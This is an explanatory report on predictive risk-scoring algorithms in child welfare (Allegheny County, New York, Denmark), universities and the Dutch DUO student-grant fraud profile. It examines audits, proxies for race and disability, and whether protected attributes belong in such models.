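Supervisors can override the defaults, but the rule of using the highest score in the home can still lead to strange results. If a report concerns a five-year-old with a score of 5, but a 15-year-old in the home has a score of 18, the screener sees a high-risk family.

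The county was using a third version by 2023. In its April 2024 paper, the county describes these rules as current and says that investigators never see the score. Because the tool's design has changed often, a criticism of one version may not apply to the next.

### The ACLU and HRDAG audit

The most detailed outside check is *The Devil is in the Details*, which Marissa Gerchick and eight colleagues published in 2023. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, worked on it with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that analyses data on rights abuses. The county gave the team anonymised records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, the weights for several versions of the algorithm, and three months of real scores from early 2021.

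The auditors mostly studied the version in use in July 2021, which they called V2.1 because it updated the second version. They compared the records of different groups, looked for people whose data differed in only one respect, and retrained the model without some predictors. They used about 70% of the investigated referrals for training and 30% for testing, following the county's own split.

The ACLU has long criticized these tools, but much of its case uses the developers' own data and performance measure. The team asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. It did not have the training records or live scores for the third version, so its numbers are for an older model.

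### Poverty, treatment and old records

A family that relies on public services leaves more records for the county to use. If two mothers are equally depressed, but one sees a therapist through Medicaid and the other pays a private therapist, only the first appears in the county's behavioural health data. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites Virginia Eubanks, who argues in her book *Automating Inequality* that risk-scoring tools oversample the poor.

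The audit shows how common these records are among reported families. The county counts a household as Black if at least one person on the referral is recorded as Black.

| Someone in the household has ever | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Been eligible for a listed public benefit | 97% | 80% |
| Been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

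A benefits record is a weak predictor of danger when at least four in five reported households have one. Including it may mainly make the few families without one look safer. The developers dropped some benefits data from the second version of the tool because the data format had changed, although they could have made that choice on policy grounds.

Using behavioural health care could raise a score directly. V2.1 included whether the alleged victim had any record of such care, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how recently a parent had used it. The auditors found several pairs of people whose data matched except for the alleged perpetrator's record. The person with the record scored between 0 and 3 points higher. Three points could take a household from 15, where the screener decides, to 18, where the default is to investigate. These pairs show that the effect existed, but not how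 many families it moved into the range where investigation is the default. A record of care also doesn't show whether someone recovered with help or is still very ill.

Other records counted no matter how old they were. The tool checked whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, even if the jail stay had not led to a conviction. One night in jail at 19 could still count against a father at 40. Larger households are more likely to include someone with such a record, and the highest-score rule then applies it to everyone. Mistakes in the data can also last. The ACLU team points to Colorado, where a similar tool draws on a state benefits database that has had systematic errors for decades.

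When the auditors retrained the model without the "ever" predictors, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, and it fell by the same amount without the juvenile probation data. Removing the behavioural health data, or all three groups at once, lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. This is strong evidence that the county could have dropped these predictors without making the overall ranking much worse. Leaving out the juvenile probation data would also have cut the share of affected families with a high-risk label by more than 10%.

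Among referrals with at least five people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Dropping the "ever" predictors would have reduced this gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. To reduce it further, the county would need to look at its other predictors and at the rule about the highest score.

### The dispute over disability

Behavioural health records also raise a legal question, because the Americans with Disabilities Act covers many mental health conditions. An Associated Press investigation found that the tool had at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders. It had also used data on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit whose recipients include disabled adults and children. WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny*, an AP story from January 2023, reports that county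 officials said they had sometimes left out disability data, but that it helped predict removals when included. They added that parents with disabilities may need extra support.

The county's claim and the audit's results can both be true, because a diagnosis may predict removal on its own and still add almost nothing to a model that already has hundreds of other facts. The argument about extra support is weaker, because a parent can need help without being dangerous. An investigation may bring a family services, but it can also end with a child being removed. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, told the AP that such data measures what people can't change instead of how they behave.

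The two lead developers, Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, left questions about the tool's inner workings to the county. Beaver County Radio's *Not magic* reports their broader defence that they work openly and publish their models. This openness helps researchers more than parents. Families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the families' scores, according to an AP story on the Pulitzer Center's website.

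The AP also reported, citing three anonymous sources, that lawyers in the Justice Department's civil rights division were looking into the tool. Two of the sources said the lawyers had urged them to file complaints. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, said she had filed one in October 2022 for a client with an intellectual disability. The department declined to comment, and the county said it had not heard from the department. No public finding appears to have followed. NCCPR, a group that campaigns against unnecessary foster care, doubts on its blog that the inquiry is still going on but has no direct information (NCCPR, 2026).

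### The Hackney family's lawsuit

The case of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, whose baby daughter entered foster care in November 2021, illustrates the dispute. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) gives the parents' account. They took the seven-month-old to a doctor because she was refusing her bottle, and a hospital then treated her for dehydration and malnutrition. A caller told the state hotline that both parents had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often to feed her. The Hackneys say that relatives helped them feed her six to nine times a day and that a caseworker wrongly recorded two or three.

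The parents sued on February 29, 2024. According to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*, the defendants are the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors. The parents allege disability discrimination, conspiracy and violations of their right to due process. They accuse staff of giving misleading evidence and withholding services the couple needed. The county does not comment on pending litigation.

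Reports differ on what had happened to the child by then. WPXI reported that the foster parents had adopted her, while Ward reported that a hearing on permanent custody was still to come in May 2024. In the latest reported step, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to a WPXI report that NCCPR cited in April 2026. The ruling allows the lawsuit to continue but does not mean that the judge accepted the parents' allegations.

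The algorithm's role is much less certain. The Hackneys and their lawyer believe it may have flagged them because of their disabilities, according to an AP story in Youth Today. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that the couple were already wondering whether their disabilities had influenced the removal when they learned that the county used the tool. According to NCCPR, their lawyers also say a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." Neither Ward nor WPXI mentions the tool when describing the complaint.

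If the caseworker did say that, it conflicts with the county's claim that caseworkers never see the score. The parents' score is not public, and even a high score would not prove that it changed the decision. A screener might well have sent the case for investigation anyway, because the hotline call described a baby in medical care whose parents were struggling to feed her. Staff also wrote about the parents' disabilities in their request to take the child. The lawsuit claims that staff discriminated against the Hackneys, which they could have done without the algorithm.

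### New York City's 279 variables

New York's model uses more local detail and is applied later in the process. The city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) introduced it in 2018 to choose which open investigations should get an extra review. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) found that it uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child was severely harmed. The agency reviews 200 or 300 cases a month. A senior specialist may then tell investigators to interview more relatives, consult lawyers or refer the family to services.

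Three of the location variables are the family's borough, zoning area and community district. The model also uses the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and earlier injuries to a child. The number of calls about a child and their length in minutes also contribute to the score, so a neighbour who makes repeated false reports could raise it. Jasmine Mitchell, a mother in Brooklyn, told The Markup that ACS had investigated her twice and found nothing, and that she felt permanently marked by being in its database.

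A neighbourhood could help predict harm if it reflects housing, hospitals or violence. But it also reflects how poor an area is and how closely ACS already watches it. In its internal audit, the agency acknowledges that geography may be a partial proxy for race, though race is not an input. ACS says it checks whether the model performs similarly for different racial groups. Retraining the model without the location variables, as the ACLU team did with other predictors in Allegheny County, would show whether ACS needs them.

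The audit found that the model identified past cases of severe harm better than the simple criteria ACS had used before, such as a child under one or a caretaker's drug use. That is a reason to prefer the model to the old criteria, but it doesn't justify keeping every variable in the model.

Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a highly critical article, lists more predictors, including whether the parent was abused as a child, the family's "financial resource management" and whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to provide basics such as food and clothing. The last predictor doesn't distinguish a parent who can't afford food and needs money from one who has food and withholds it, which may be abuse.

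Defector reports that ACS now has six algorithms. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* says that, in addition to the extra reviews, the agency classifies families as high or low risk when deciding whether they are ready to leave its preventive services, and uses risk scores to evaluate the organisations that provide those services. Families may therefore be scored both when ACS investigates them and when they try to leave its services. They are unlikely to know, since ACS does not tell parents, their lawyers or even its caseworkers when the original model flags a case.

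### What the case notes add

The variables that The Markup describes include a caretaker's mental health, but nothing comparable to support from relatives and friends. The files of Karlena Hamblin, a Brooklyn mother, show what this can miss. She grew up in foster care, lost her son to it after a period of severe depression, and was under ACS supervision with her baby daughter in 2025. Summaries of her meetings with the agency list her past diagnoses, but they also include comments that she "advocates well for herself and her children" and has support from relatives and friends. Hamblin does not know whether the model ever flagged her.

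Researchers have used computers to search large sets of case notes for such missing information. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* describes earlier work in which Saxena and colleagues found signs of caseworkers' unseen labour, the limits the system puts on them, and the balance of power between the people in a case. A field for "parent missed visit" leaves all of that out, but the notes might record that the agency had moved the visit to a time when the parent had to work.

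Saxena and Guha also draw on research showing that families face several risks at once and that these risks change over time. A mother may lose her flat in March and find another in June, while a score from April is still based on her being homeless. The same research describes the child welfare system as a source of risk, because it can subject families to constant surveillance and arbitrary decisions. The predictors in Allegheny County and New York use earlier contact with the agency as information about the family, so they cannot record harm that the agency caused.

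Adding the notes to a model could introduce bias along with the missing details. NCCPR describes an experiment in which more than 400 caseworkers in Poland read a summary of the same case, some in the voice of a professional and others in the voice of a family member. The facts were identical, but those who read the professional version reached more negative conclusions about the family. The agency notes a model would learn from are nearly always in the professional's voice.

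## Student records as predictors

Universities, like child welfare agencies, score people using records that staff and software created for other purposes. A lecturer marks an essay to assess the essay, and a course website routinely logs clicks. When analysts use these marks or clicks in a model, they assume that the data measure something about the student, such as ability, effort or money. This assumption is often wrong because the records also depend on what the university did.

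### Grades and course choices

Past grades are the most direct evidence of how a student will do, since the outcome being predicted is usually also grades. But they also depend on how hard the course was and how strictly the lecturer marked it. A new student also has no university average until the first courses are over. Even an accurate grade doesn't show why a student did badly. A student who fails chemistry because he works nights needs different help from one who never learned algebra.

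Entrance tests can supply missing data on new students, but many American colleges stopped requiring them during the pandemic, so admissions staff had less information for comparing applicants. Researchers have responded by training models on past applications and the decisions staff made about them.

Course records cover how many courses a student takes, which ones and in what order. Analysts may treat them as a sign of progress or commitment. A light course load could mean that a student is losing interest, but it could also mean that she has a baby or that a class she needed was full. In one paper that McConvey and colleagues describe, researchers used grade histories to recommend courses in which a student was likely to succeed. Such recommendations may keep some students from failing, but they could also steer a student away from a statistics course that her chosen career requires.

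### Clicks and the badly designed course

Learning management systems supply much more data than grade books do. The higher education review includes 18 papers that used this data. Eight predicted grades, six predicted retention, three predicted engagement and one gave course advice. One of the 18 papers used measures such as the time since a student's last click, the number of clicks in the past seven days and the number of clicks in the discussion forums.

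Researchers use counts of students' activity on course websites as a measure of engagement. McConvey and colleagues object that watching a video may not show as much engagement as joining a discussion, and that a few long sessions may be as useful as many short ones. The counts also depend on the website and on how the lecturer uses it, which can differ between two courses in the same department.

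Suppose a university estimates the chance that a student will fail a course from nothing but clicks:

z = 0.2 − 0.05 × (clicks in the past week)

It then converts z to a probability with the same formula as the invented county.

Two equally hard-working students take statistics with different lecturers. The first lecturer puts every reading, quiz and video on its own page. The second posts one long file at the start of term and collects homework on paper.

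| | First course | Second course |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in the past week | 40 | 6 |
| Total (z) | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Estimated chance of failing (p) | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Flag at a threshold of 0.30 | no | yes |

The second student gets an email offering help, and so do most of her classmates. Her course is just old-fashioned, but if it had broken links or pages that don't load on a phone, the university would be treating a fault in the course as a problem with thirty students. McConvey and colleagues note that in the models they reviewed, low activity leads to an intervention with the student, not a review of the course. Anyone who sorted the flags by course would see the pattern, but an adviser with a list of names has little reason to do that.

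More clicks don't always mean a student is doing well. A student who can't find an assignment may click through twenty pages looking for it, and each click lowers her estimated risk.

The university could compare students with their own classmates instead. Six clicks would then be normal in the second course, and the system would not flag the student. But this would hide a course in which every student had lost interest, because none of them would stand out. A safer design would score students against their classmates and separately send each course's average to the people who run it.

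### Family income, parents' education and location

Of the six papers in the higher education review that used household finances, four used parental income, one used family assets and one used the need for financial aid. In a dropout model, income is meant to indicate whether a student can afford to stay, but it can't show whether her parents pay for anything or whether one of them has just lost a job. An enrolment office may use the same figure to estimate how much a family will pay. A low income could therefore lead one office to offer a student extra support and another to calculate the smallest scholarship she would accept.

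Parents' education usually enters a model as a yes-or-no field for whether the student is the first in the family to go to university. Analysts use it as a proxy for how much help the family can give with deadlines and unfamiliar rules. The field counts only parents' degrees, though a sister who graduated last year may be more help than a father who graduated thirty years ago. Even if a student's income and parents' education predict dropout well, they give an adviser few ideas about what to do, because the adviser can't change them.

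Location can mean a home address, a high school or a distance. Vendors of enrolment software group applicants by school and by how far they would travel, according to *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, a 2021 report from the Brookings think tank. Distance may well help predict who will enrol, but it also carries information about income and race, as do the neighbourhood variables in New York's child welfare model.

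### Tutoring for one student, refusal for another

Suppose a model gives someone a 40% chance of leaving before graduation. If she is already enrolled, the university might offer her tutoring. If she would have stayed anyway, the mistake does her little harm, though another student may have missed out on the tutor's time. If she is still an applicant, the university might turn her down, and no one will ever learn whether she would have graduated.

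In the higher education review, predicted retention from the master's programme model was used in this second way. Both kinds of system can have the same predictors and target outcome, so a list of a model's inputs won't show which kind it is.

A university that collects data to help students can also use it later to weed them out, and students have no guarantee against this. McConvey and Guha (2024), in *This is not a data problem*, mention Simon Newman, who as president of Mount St. Mary's University proposed using predictive analytics to weed out students who were unlikely to graduate.

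### "Everything we can find" at an Ontario college

McConvey and Guha studied Centennial College, one of Ontario's 24 public colleges, from May to August 2023. McConvey was a full-time employee there, which gave her good access but also meant that she was interviewing people at her own workplace. The pair interviewed 33 people:

- 13 managers, directors, deans and vice presidents
- 7 professors and academic chairs
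- 6 data analysts
- 4 students
- 2 learning technology specialists
- 1 adviser

This makes the study much better evidence of how managers and analysts saw the system than of how students did.

The college used algorithms to predict whether each applicant would enrol, how many students each programme would get, and whether each student would graduate. The graduation prediction feeds an Early Alert System that sorts students into red, yellow and green. The college introduced this system in 2022–23, after several earlier versions. It scores people before they arrive, using information from their applications, and rescores them every semester.

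One participant described the data for these scores as "everything, everything we can find", including high school records and all demographic information. For enrolled students, the college added grades, registration and financial records. It had not yet used clicks from the learning management system, but a member of the data team called that the next step.

One data scientist built the models with DataRobot, a commercial product that cleans the data, fills in missing values, tests various algorithms and recommends one. The data scientist could choose the predictors but had little control over the rest of the process, so the main way to improve a model was to try more data about students.

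Grade average was the strongest predictor of graduation for students already at the college, while for new students it was a combination of age, programme and application season. This surprised the advising team, who had their own rules of thumb for spotting students in difficulty. No one could explain why those three factors predicted graduation, so the advisers couldn't design support around them.

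The college decides which programmes to run and when they start. If students who begin in winter leave more often, something may be wrong with the winter intake. But as with the badly designed course, the college uses the score only to help individual students.

The data team kept the model's accuracy confidential. One member would say only that it was "more than half" and that the team wouldn't use a model below 60%. A model could pass that test by predicting the most common outcome for everyone. The advisers trusted the data team to check for bias, but the team had no process beyond what DataRobot did automatically. McConvey and Guha did not test the model for bias either, so they show that harm could go unnoticed but don't establish whether any occurred.

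The researchers attribute all this mainly to financial pressure. Public funding had fallen from 54% to 32% of Ontario colleges' income in a decade, and the province had frozen tuition for Canadian students. Colleges turned to international students, whose numbers grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019. A vice president told the researchers that the college was "still responsible for turning a profit" to reinvest in growth, and the interviews also covered selling the international enrolment model to others. In their account, financial pressure leads the college to adopt algorithms, which need more data, so the college watches students more closely. The business division, which controls the data, gains influence over teaching staff and students and can use that influence to seek further savings.

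The executives' own comments support the financial part of this account well. The researchers also warn that students may change how they study to avoid a bad label, an idea they take from Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance. That is less convincing for this college, since they also report that students didn't know the system existed and so couldn't easily adapt to it. Students might adapt if the college began tracking their clicks and they found out.

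### How software sets a scholarship

Centennial used its enrolment forecasts to plan staffing, space and budgets. Many American colleges also use such forecasts to decide how much each student will pay. Brookings describes two steps, which come after the college has chosen whom to admit.

A college or its vendor fits a model to data on past applicants and uses it to estimate how likely each newly admitted applicant is to enrol. The predictors include grades, test scores, financial aid forms, home location and demographics. Many colleges add signs of interest, such as attendance at recruitment events and the share of the college's emails that an applicant reads. The size of the scholarship is also a predictor, so staff can change the offer and see how the estimate changes.

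The second step is to choose the offers. A college that wants the most tuition revenue would look for the set of scholarships that makes this total as large as possible:

sum over all applicants of p(scholarship) × (tuition − scholarship)

Here p(scholarship) is the estimated chance that an applicant will enrol if offered a scholarship of that amount. In an invented example, tuition is $30,000 and the college chooses between two offers for each of two applicants.

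| | Chance of enrolling | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant C, offered $5,000 | 30% | $7,500 |
| Applicant C, offered $10,000 | 33% | $6,600 |
| Applicant D, offered $5,000 | 10% | $2,500 |
| Applicant D, offered $10,000 | 25% | $5,000 |

The college does best by offering C $5,000 and D $10,000. C gets less because the extra money would hardly change her decision. She may be rich, or she may have applied to no other college. The formula includes neither her need nor her merit unless the college adds it as a constraint.

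In 2021 most colleges still compared a handful of scholarship plans by hand, often with a consultant. An optimisation algorithm can compare thousands, within limits such as a total budget or a rule that applicants with higher ratings must get larger merit awards. University of Washington researchers tried this at a large public university, where it raised enrolment among admitted out-of-state applicants from 12.1% to 14.8%. The baseline was a consultant's existing algorithm, so the gain over no algorithm might have been larger. The new plan gave out less aid and added a lower scholarship tier worth 4–8% of tuition. In a simulation with data from Southern Illinois University Carbondale, the algorithm also produced smaller scholarships, but the university never used it.

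Brookings estimates that at least 700 institutions buy enrolment algorithms. The estimate covers all enrolment algorithms, not only those that set scholarships. It is close to the sum of the main vendors' client numbers, so it may count colleges with two vendors twice.

The report's larger criticism is that colleges use these tools to raise enrolment when they could use them to raise graduation rates. It cites a study in which an extra $1,000 in merit aid raised the odds of graduating by about 0.9%, while an extra $1,000 in unsubsidised loans cut low-income students' likelihood of graduating by more than 5%. A student who enrols with the smallest scholarship they would accept may borrow the difference and then drop out in debt. This is plausible, but no one has shown that the algorithms cause it, and colleges and vendors don't publish the data needed to check. An algorithm might also lead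 some students to choose a college that offers them more aid.

Signs of an applicant's interest in a college can mislead a model, just as clicks on a course website can. Brookings gives the example of an applicant with a vision impairment who rarely uses a college's website because the pages are badly designed. The model may treat the applicant as uninterested and a less worthwhile candidate for a scholarship.

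### The Dutch fraud profile

From 2012 to June 2023, the Dutch government's student finance agency, DUO, used student records to look for fraud in its grant for students who live away from their parents. It scored recipients on the risk that they still lived at home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), one of several studies of the score, explains that fixed rules gave higher scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived near their parents.

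The education minister set out the whole process for parliament in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024):

1. Software gave every grant recipient risk points and one of six risk categories.
2. DUO staff went through the list, looked at each student's living situation and chose whom to visit.
3. An outside firm visited the address or questioned neighbours, and wrote a report.
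4. DUO decided whether the student was entitled to the grant. If not, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

The rules did not include ethnicity or nationality, but distance from the parents' home worked as a proxy. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that students with a non-European migration background tend to live closer to their parents after moving out. In a study for DUO based on national statistics, the organisation Algorithm Audit found that the software rated these students high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then picked them for home visits 6.2 times as often.

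The score accounts for only part of that gap, because even among low-risk students, those with a migration background were 1.8 times as likely to be selected for a visit. The investigators found no sign that individual officials had intentionally discriminated. Ministerie van OCW suggests the working instructions may have contributed, for example by exempting student houses from visits. The accounting firm PwC also found it likely that DUO checked students in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin more often than their risk scores warranted.

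Researchers tested the profile's three criteria against random checks from 2014 and 2017 and found that age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify including them. Distance was somewhat predictive, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. DUO had made those random checks years earlier, so it could have discovered much of this long before it stopped using the profile. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* argues that the profile discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race.

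Journalists revealed the problem in June 2023 after asking 70 lawyers about their cases, of whom 32 replied. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports that 367 of these lawyers' 376 cases involved a student with a migration background. The lawyers who replied may not have been typical, but the later audits found a similar pattern. The minister stopped the risk-based selection immediately.

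In October 2024 a court excluded DUO's evidence against one student because the agency had obtained it through indirect discrimination. The next month the government decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the profile since 2012. The decision covers about 10,000 students and should cost €47 million, plus €14 million for administration.

The government has since accepted that it must also pay damages. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out the offers.

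| Students | Number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit but no penalty | about 12,000 | €500 |
| Home visit and a fine or repayment demand | about 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Home visit during trials in 2009–2012 | up to 4,000 | the same amounts, if they come forward |

The ministry expects this to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration. Some of the money will go to students who cheated, because DUO can't identify them without the unlawful evidence. In a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, Boomsma (2026) agreed that people wrongly accused of fraud deserve compensation but objected to the planned €2,000 payments.

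DUO began paying refunds in September 2025, starting with the simplest files, and expects to finish in 2028. The ministry aimed to start on damages after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030. Meanwhile, DUO chooses students for checks at random. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), DUO has tried asking randomly chosen students for written proof of where they live, such as a rental contract. Many sent it, and DUO will make this request a regular step before it considers a home visit. It hopes to have the full new process running during the 2026–27 academic year.

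DUO is building a secure environment to test a new risk-scoring model, which is meant to be effective without discriminating, even indirectly through a proxy. Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reports that a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government in June 2026 to stop such data-driven profiling altogether, and named DUO as an example. The ministry currently lacks enough clean data from past checks to validate a new model.

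## Protected attributes: used, left out or inferred

DUO's rules did not mention ethnicity, yet its staff visited students with a migration background far more often than others. A designer who wants to prevent such a disparity can leave the protected attribute out of the model, include it as a predictor, or use it to correct the scores afterwards. Each choice has serious defenders, partly because people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment.

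### The arguments for each choice

Supporters of dropping the attribute argue that institutions shouldn't judge people by the record of a group. A university that rates a new student as high risk partly because she is Black is holding the results of earlier Black students against her. Dropping the attribute is also easy to explain, but proxies for it remain in the data. Oregon's Department of Human Services concluded in a 2019 report on its own screening tool that there was no realistic way to remove demographic information from old records.

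Supporters of including a protected attribute argue that the same fact can mean different things in different groups. A model without the attribute has to treat that fact the same way for everyone. Including it, however, may also lead the model to learn stereotypes from old records.

A designer can correct unequal results by keeping the model's estimates and setting a different threshold for each group, or by adjusting the data or the way the model learns. These corrections act directly on the disparities people complain about, but two families with the same estimated risk may then get different labels because of their race.

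### A worked example

Suppose a county scores 1,000 white and 1,000 Black families only on whether it has already received three or more reports about them. Courts later remove children from 95 families in each group. But neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily, often for less serious concerns.

| | White families | Black families | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more reports | 100 | 300 | 400 |
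| Of these, child placed | 50 (50%) | 60 (20%) | 110 (27.5%) |
| Fewer reports | 900 | 700 | 1,600 |
| Of these, child placed | 45 (5%) | 35 (5%) | 80 (5%) |

A model that leaves out race can only use the last column. It gives every family with three or more reports a 27.5% chance of placement and every other family 5%. At a threshold of 25%, the county flags 300 Black families and 100 white ones, though courts remove children from both groups equally often.

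If the analysts include race, they can fit this model:

z = −2.94 + 2.94 × (three or more reports) − 1.39 × (three or more reports and Black)

The last term is an interaction, a weight that applies only when two facts are both true. Here it makes frequent reports count for less when the family is Black. The estimate falls to 20% for a frequently reported Black family and rises to 50% for a frequently reported white family. A single weight for race could not do this properly, because it would also lower the scores of Black families with few reports.

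The new estimates are more accurate for both groups, but at the same threshold the county now flags 100 white families and no Black families. It misses all 95 Black families whose children courts later remove, where before it missed 35. Most people would welcome fewer needless investigations, but if a flag led to tutoring instead of an investigation, the same change would take help away from 300 students, 60 of whom would go on to drop out.

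The example also assumes that placement measures danger equally well in both groups. If courts removed Black children more readily than white children in the same circumstances, a model that used race would treat being Black as a risk factor and could give worse results than one that left race out.

### Dropout models with and without the attributes

*Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) compared models that included protected attributes with models that left them out. The data covered 93,457 campus students and 24,198 students on fully online degrees at one of the largest public universities in the United States. The models used data from students' first autumn term to predict which students would not return the next autumn. About 17% of campus students and 41% of online students did not return.

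One set of models had 58 predictors, mostly about grades, courses and earlier education. Four were protected attributes:

- gender
- being the first in the family to go to university
- belonging to an underrepresented minority, which meant anyone not Asian or white
- high financial need

The other set left these four out. The researchers used both logistic regression and gradient boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. They trained the models on earlier cohorts and tested them on students who started in autumn 2018, much as a university would have to do in practice. The boosted trees did slightly better, with these results:

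| | Online, with attributes | Online, without | Campus, with attributes | Campus, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students classified correctly | 75.8% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Dropouts identified | 67.3% | 67.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Returning students identified | 82.4% | 82.3% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. One reason is that the four attributes were poor predictors of dropout at this university, even in combination. The researchers also checked whether the other predictors already contained the same information, and found this plausible only for gender. This proxy effect is weaker than might be expected from Oregon DHS's warning, perhaps because the predictors did not include a home address or the name of a high school.

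Yu and colleagues measured fairness by comparing the three rates in the table between groups, such as students with high and low financial need. The campus model had gaps in all three rates for all four attributes, and the gaps were largely the same whether or not the model used the attributes.

Including the attributes slightly changed the order in which the model ranked students by risk. Online students with high financial need moved down an average of 60 places in a list of 6,939, while those with low need moved up about 105. On campus, first-generation students moved down 62 places in a list of 14,275. Groups with higher dropout rates generally moved down. This is consistent with the worked example, in which a model without the attribute overstates the risk for one group.

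Yu and colleagues consider this a small gain in fairness and recommend including the attributes, although McConvey and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the study. The accuracy figures are consistent with either policy. The argument from the rankings is weaker, because a student who moves down the list may lose an offer of help. A university like this one could leave the attributes out of the score with almost no loss of accuracy and keep them to check for errors. Yu and colleagues note that the attributes might matter more where dropout rates differ more between groups.

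*Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, from the American Educational Research Association, describes a later study in which researchers used national data on 15,244 students to build models that predicted whether a student would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of high school. The models were less accurate for students from racial minorities, and no single correction removed the disparities.

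Education Week (2024) reports that ACT and SAT scores strongly predict later achievement but are closely linked to race, and that low scores can be less accurate in predicting whether Black and Hispanic students will earn a degree. The researchers added more examples of successful students from different backgrounds to the data, but this was not enough to remove the bias. Their Brookings article, *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, points out that models often leave out campus climate and family support, which may be especially important for minority students. Adjusting for race cannot replace this missing information.

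### Race in commercial advising software

Many universities buy their models, so a vendor may decide whether a model uses race, or may leave that decision to administrators who don't notice they have it. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) is about Navigate, EAB's advising software, which more than 500 schools used. Navigate estimated how likely students were to drop out if they stayed in their chosen major.

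In data The Markup obtained from four large public universities, EAB's software rated Black students as high risk at two to four times the rate of white students. Nearly all the universities that the reporters examined used race in their models, and several used it as a "high impact predictor", one of the variables with the most influence on the score. Feathers's original investigation, *Major Universities Are Using Race as a “High Impact Predictor”*, reports that EAB trained the models on each university's own records, going back two to ten or more years. If a chemistry department had treated Black students badly for a decade, the model could learn to rate Black chemistry students as high risk.

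Advisers saw whether a student was at high, moderate or low risk. A function called Major Explorer showed how the risk might fall if the student changed majors. Experts told The Markup that this was likely to push Black students out of science, maths and engineering. Faculty and advisers had rarely learned how the scores worked, and administrators at Texas A&M did not know that race was a variable.

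The difference in risk labels does not show how many students the software misjudged, which would require comparing the labels with who actually left. It also does not show that anyone changed major because of a score. But the design could plausibly cause this harm, because an adviser who wants to help can lower a student's displayed risk by suggesting an easier subject.

EAB replied that its partner schools disagreed about the value of demographic data and that it was reviewing the use of such data with them. The universities' responses varied:

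- Texas A&M said it would stop showing the scores to advisers and asked EAB for models without race.
- The University of Houston made no changes.
- The University of Massachusetts Amherst appeared to have hidden the scores from some users, but one professor could still see them.
- Four other universities did not answer The Markup's questions.

Iris Palmer, an adviser at the think tank New America who has written a guide to these systems, doubted that removing race would necessarily help. She told The Markup that algorithms can infer race from combinations of facts such as zip code, high school and family income. To find out whether its new models were better, Texas A&M would need to compare their scores and errors by race.

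### A child's age in Denmark

Age is a harder case than race because there can be good reasons to treat children of different ages differently. A toddler depends completely on adults and can't easily tell a teacher about abuse. The neglect checklist described earlier therefore gives extra points for a child under two, while a Danish tool gave younger children lower risk scores.

Danish caseworkers have 24 hours to make an initial assessment after a notification of concern about a child. A research team built an algorithm, Decision Support, to help them. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained its formula through a freedom of information request (*Failing Our Youngest*, 2024). The formula had nine variables, and age had the largest weight. Each year of age added about 0.011 to the raw total. A first notification of physical or sexual abuse added about 0.19, roughly the same as being 17 years older.

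The tool converted the raw total to a score from 1 to 10. To see the effect of age, the auditors entered invented children into the formula. A newborn with one notification, whose parents had a substance abuse problem, scored 6. A 12-year-old with one notification for something like skipping school scored 7. A 17-year-old with no notifications scored 8. Caseworkers would not normally score the 17-year-old, because the tool was for children with a notification, but one minor notification would have raised the score to 9.

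Two municipalities tested the tool on 208 cases in 2018 and 2019. Social workers changed their ratings in 21% of cases after seeing the tool's score. In one case, the tool gave a score of 1 to a two-year-old referred for suspected neglect. The social worker had rated the child's risk as 9 and kept that rating after seeing the score. In another case, the tool gave a score of 10 to a 16-year-old referred for a crime, and the social worker raised her rating from 4 to 8.

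The auditors think the model's weight on age comes mainly from the records. Danish authorities receive more notifications about older children and place them outside the home more often, and the developers trained the model only on children with at least one notification. Small children may suffer abuse that nobody reports. Removing age from the model would not have fully solved this, because the number of notifications also rises with age and would have reproduced some of the same pattern.

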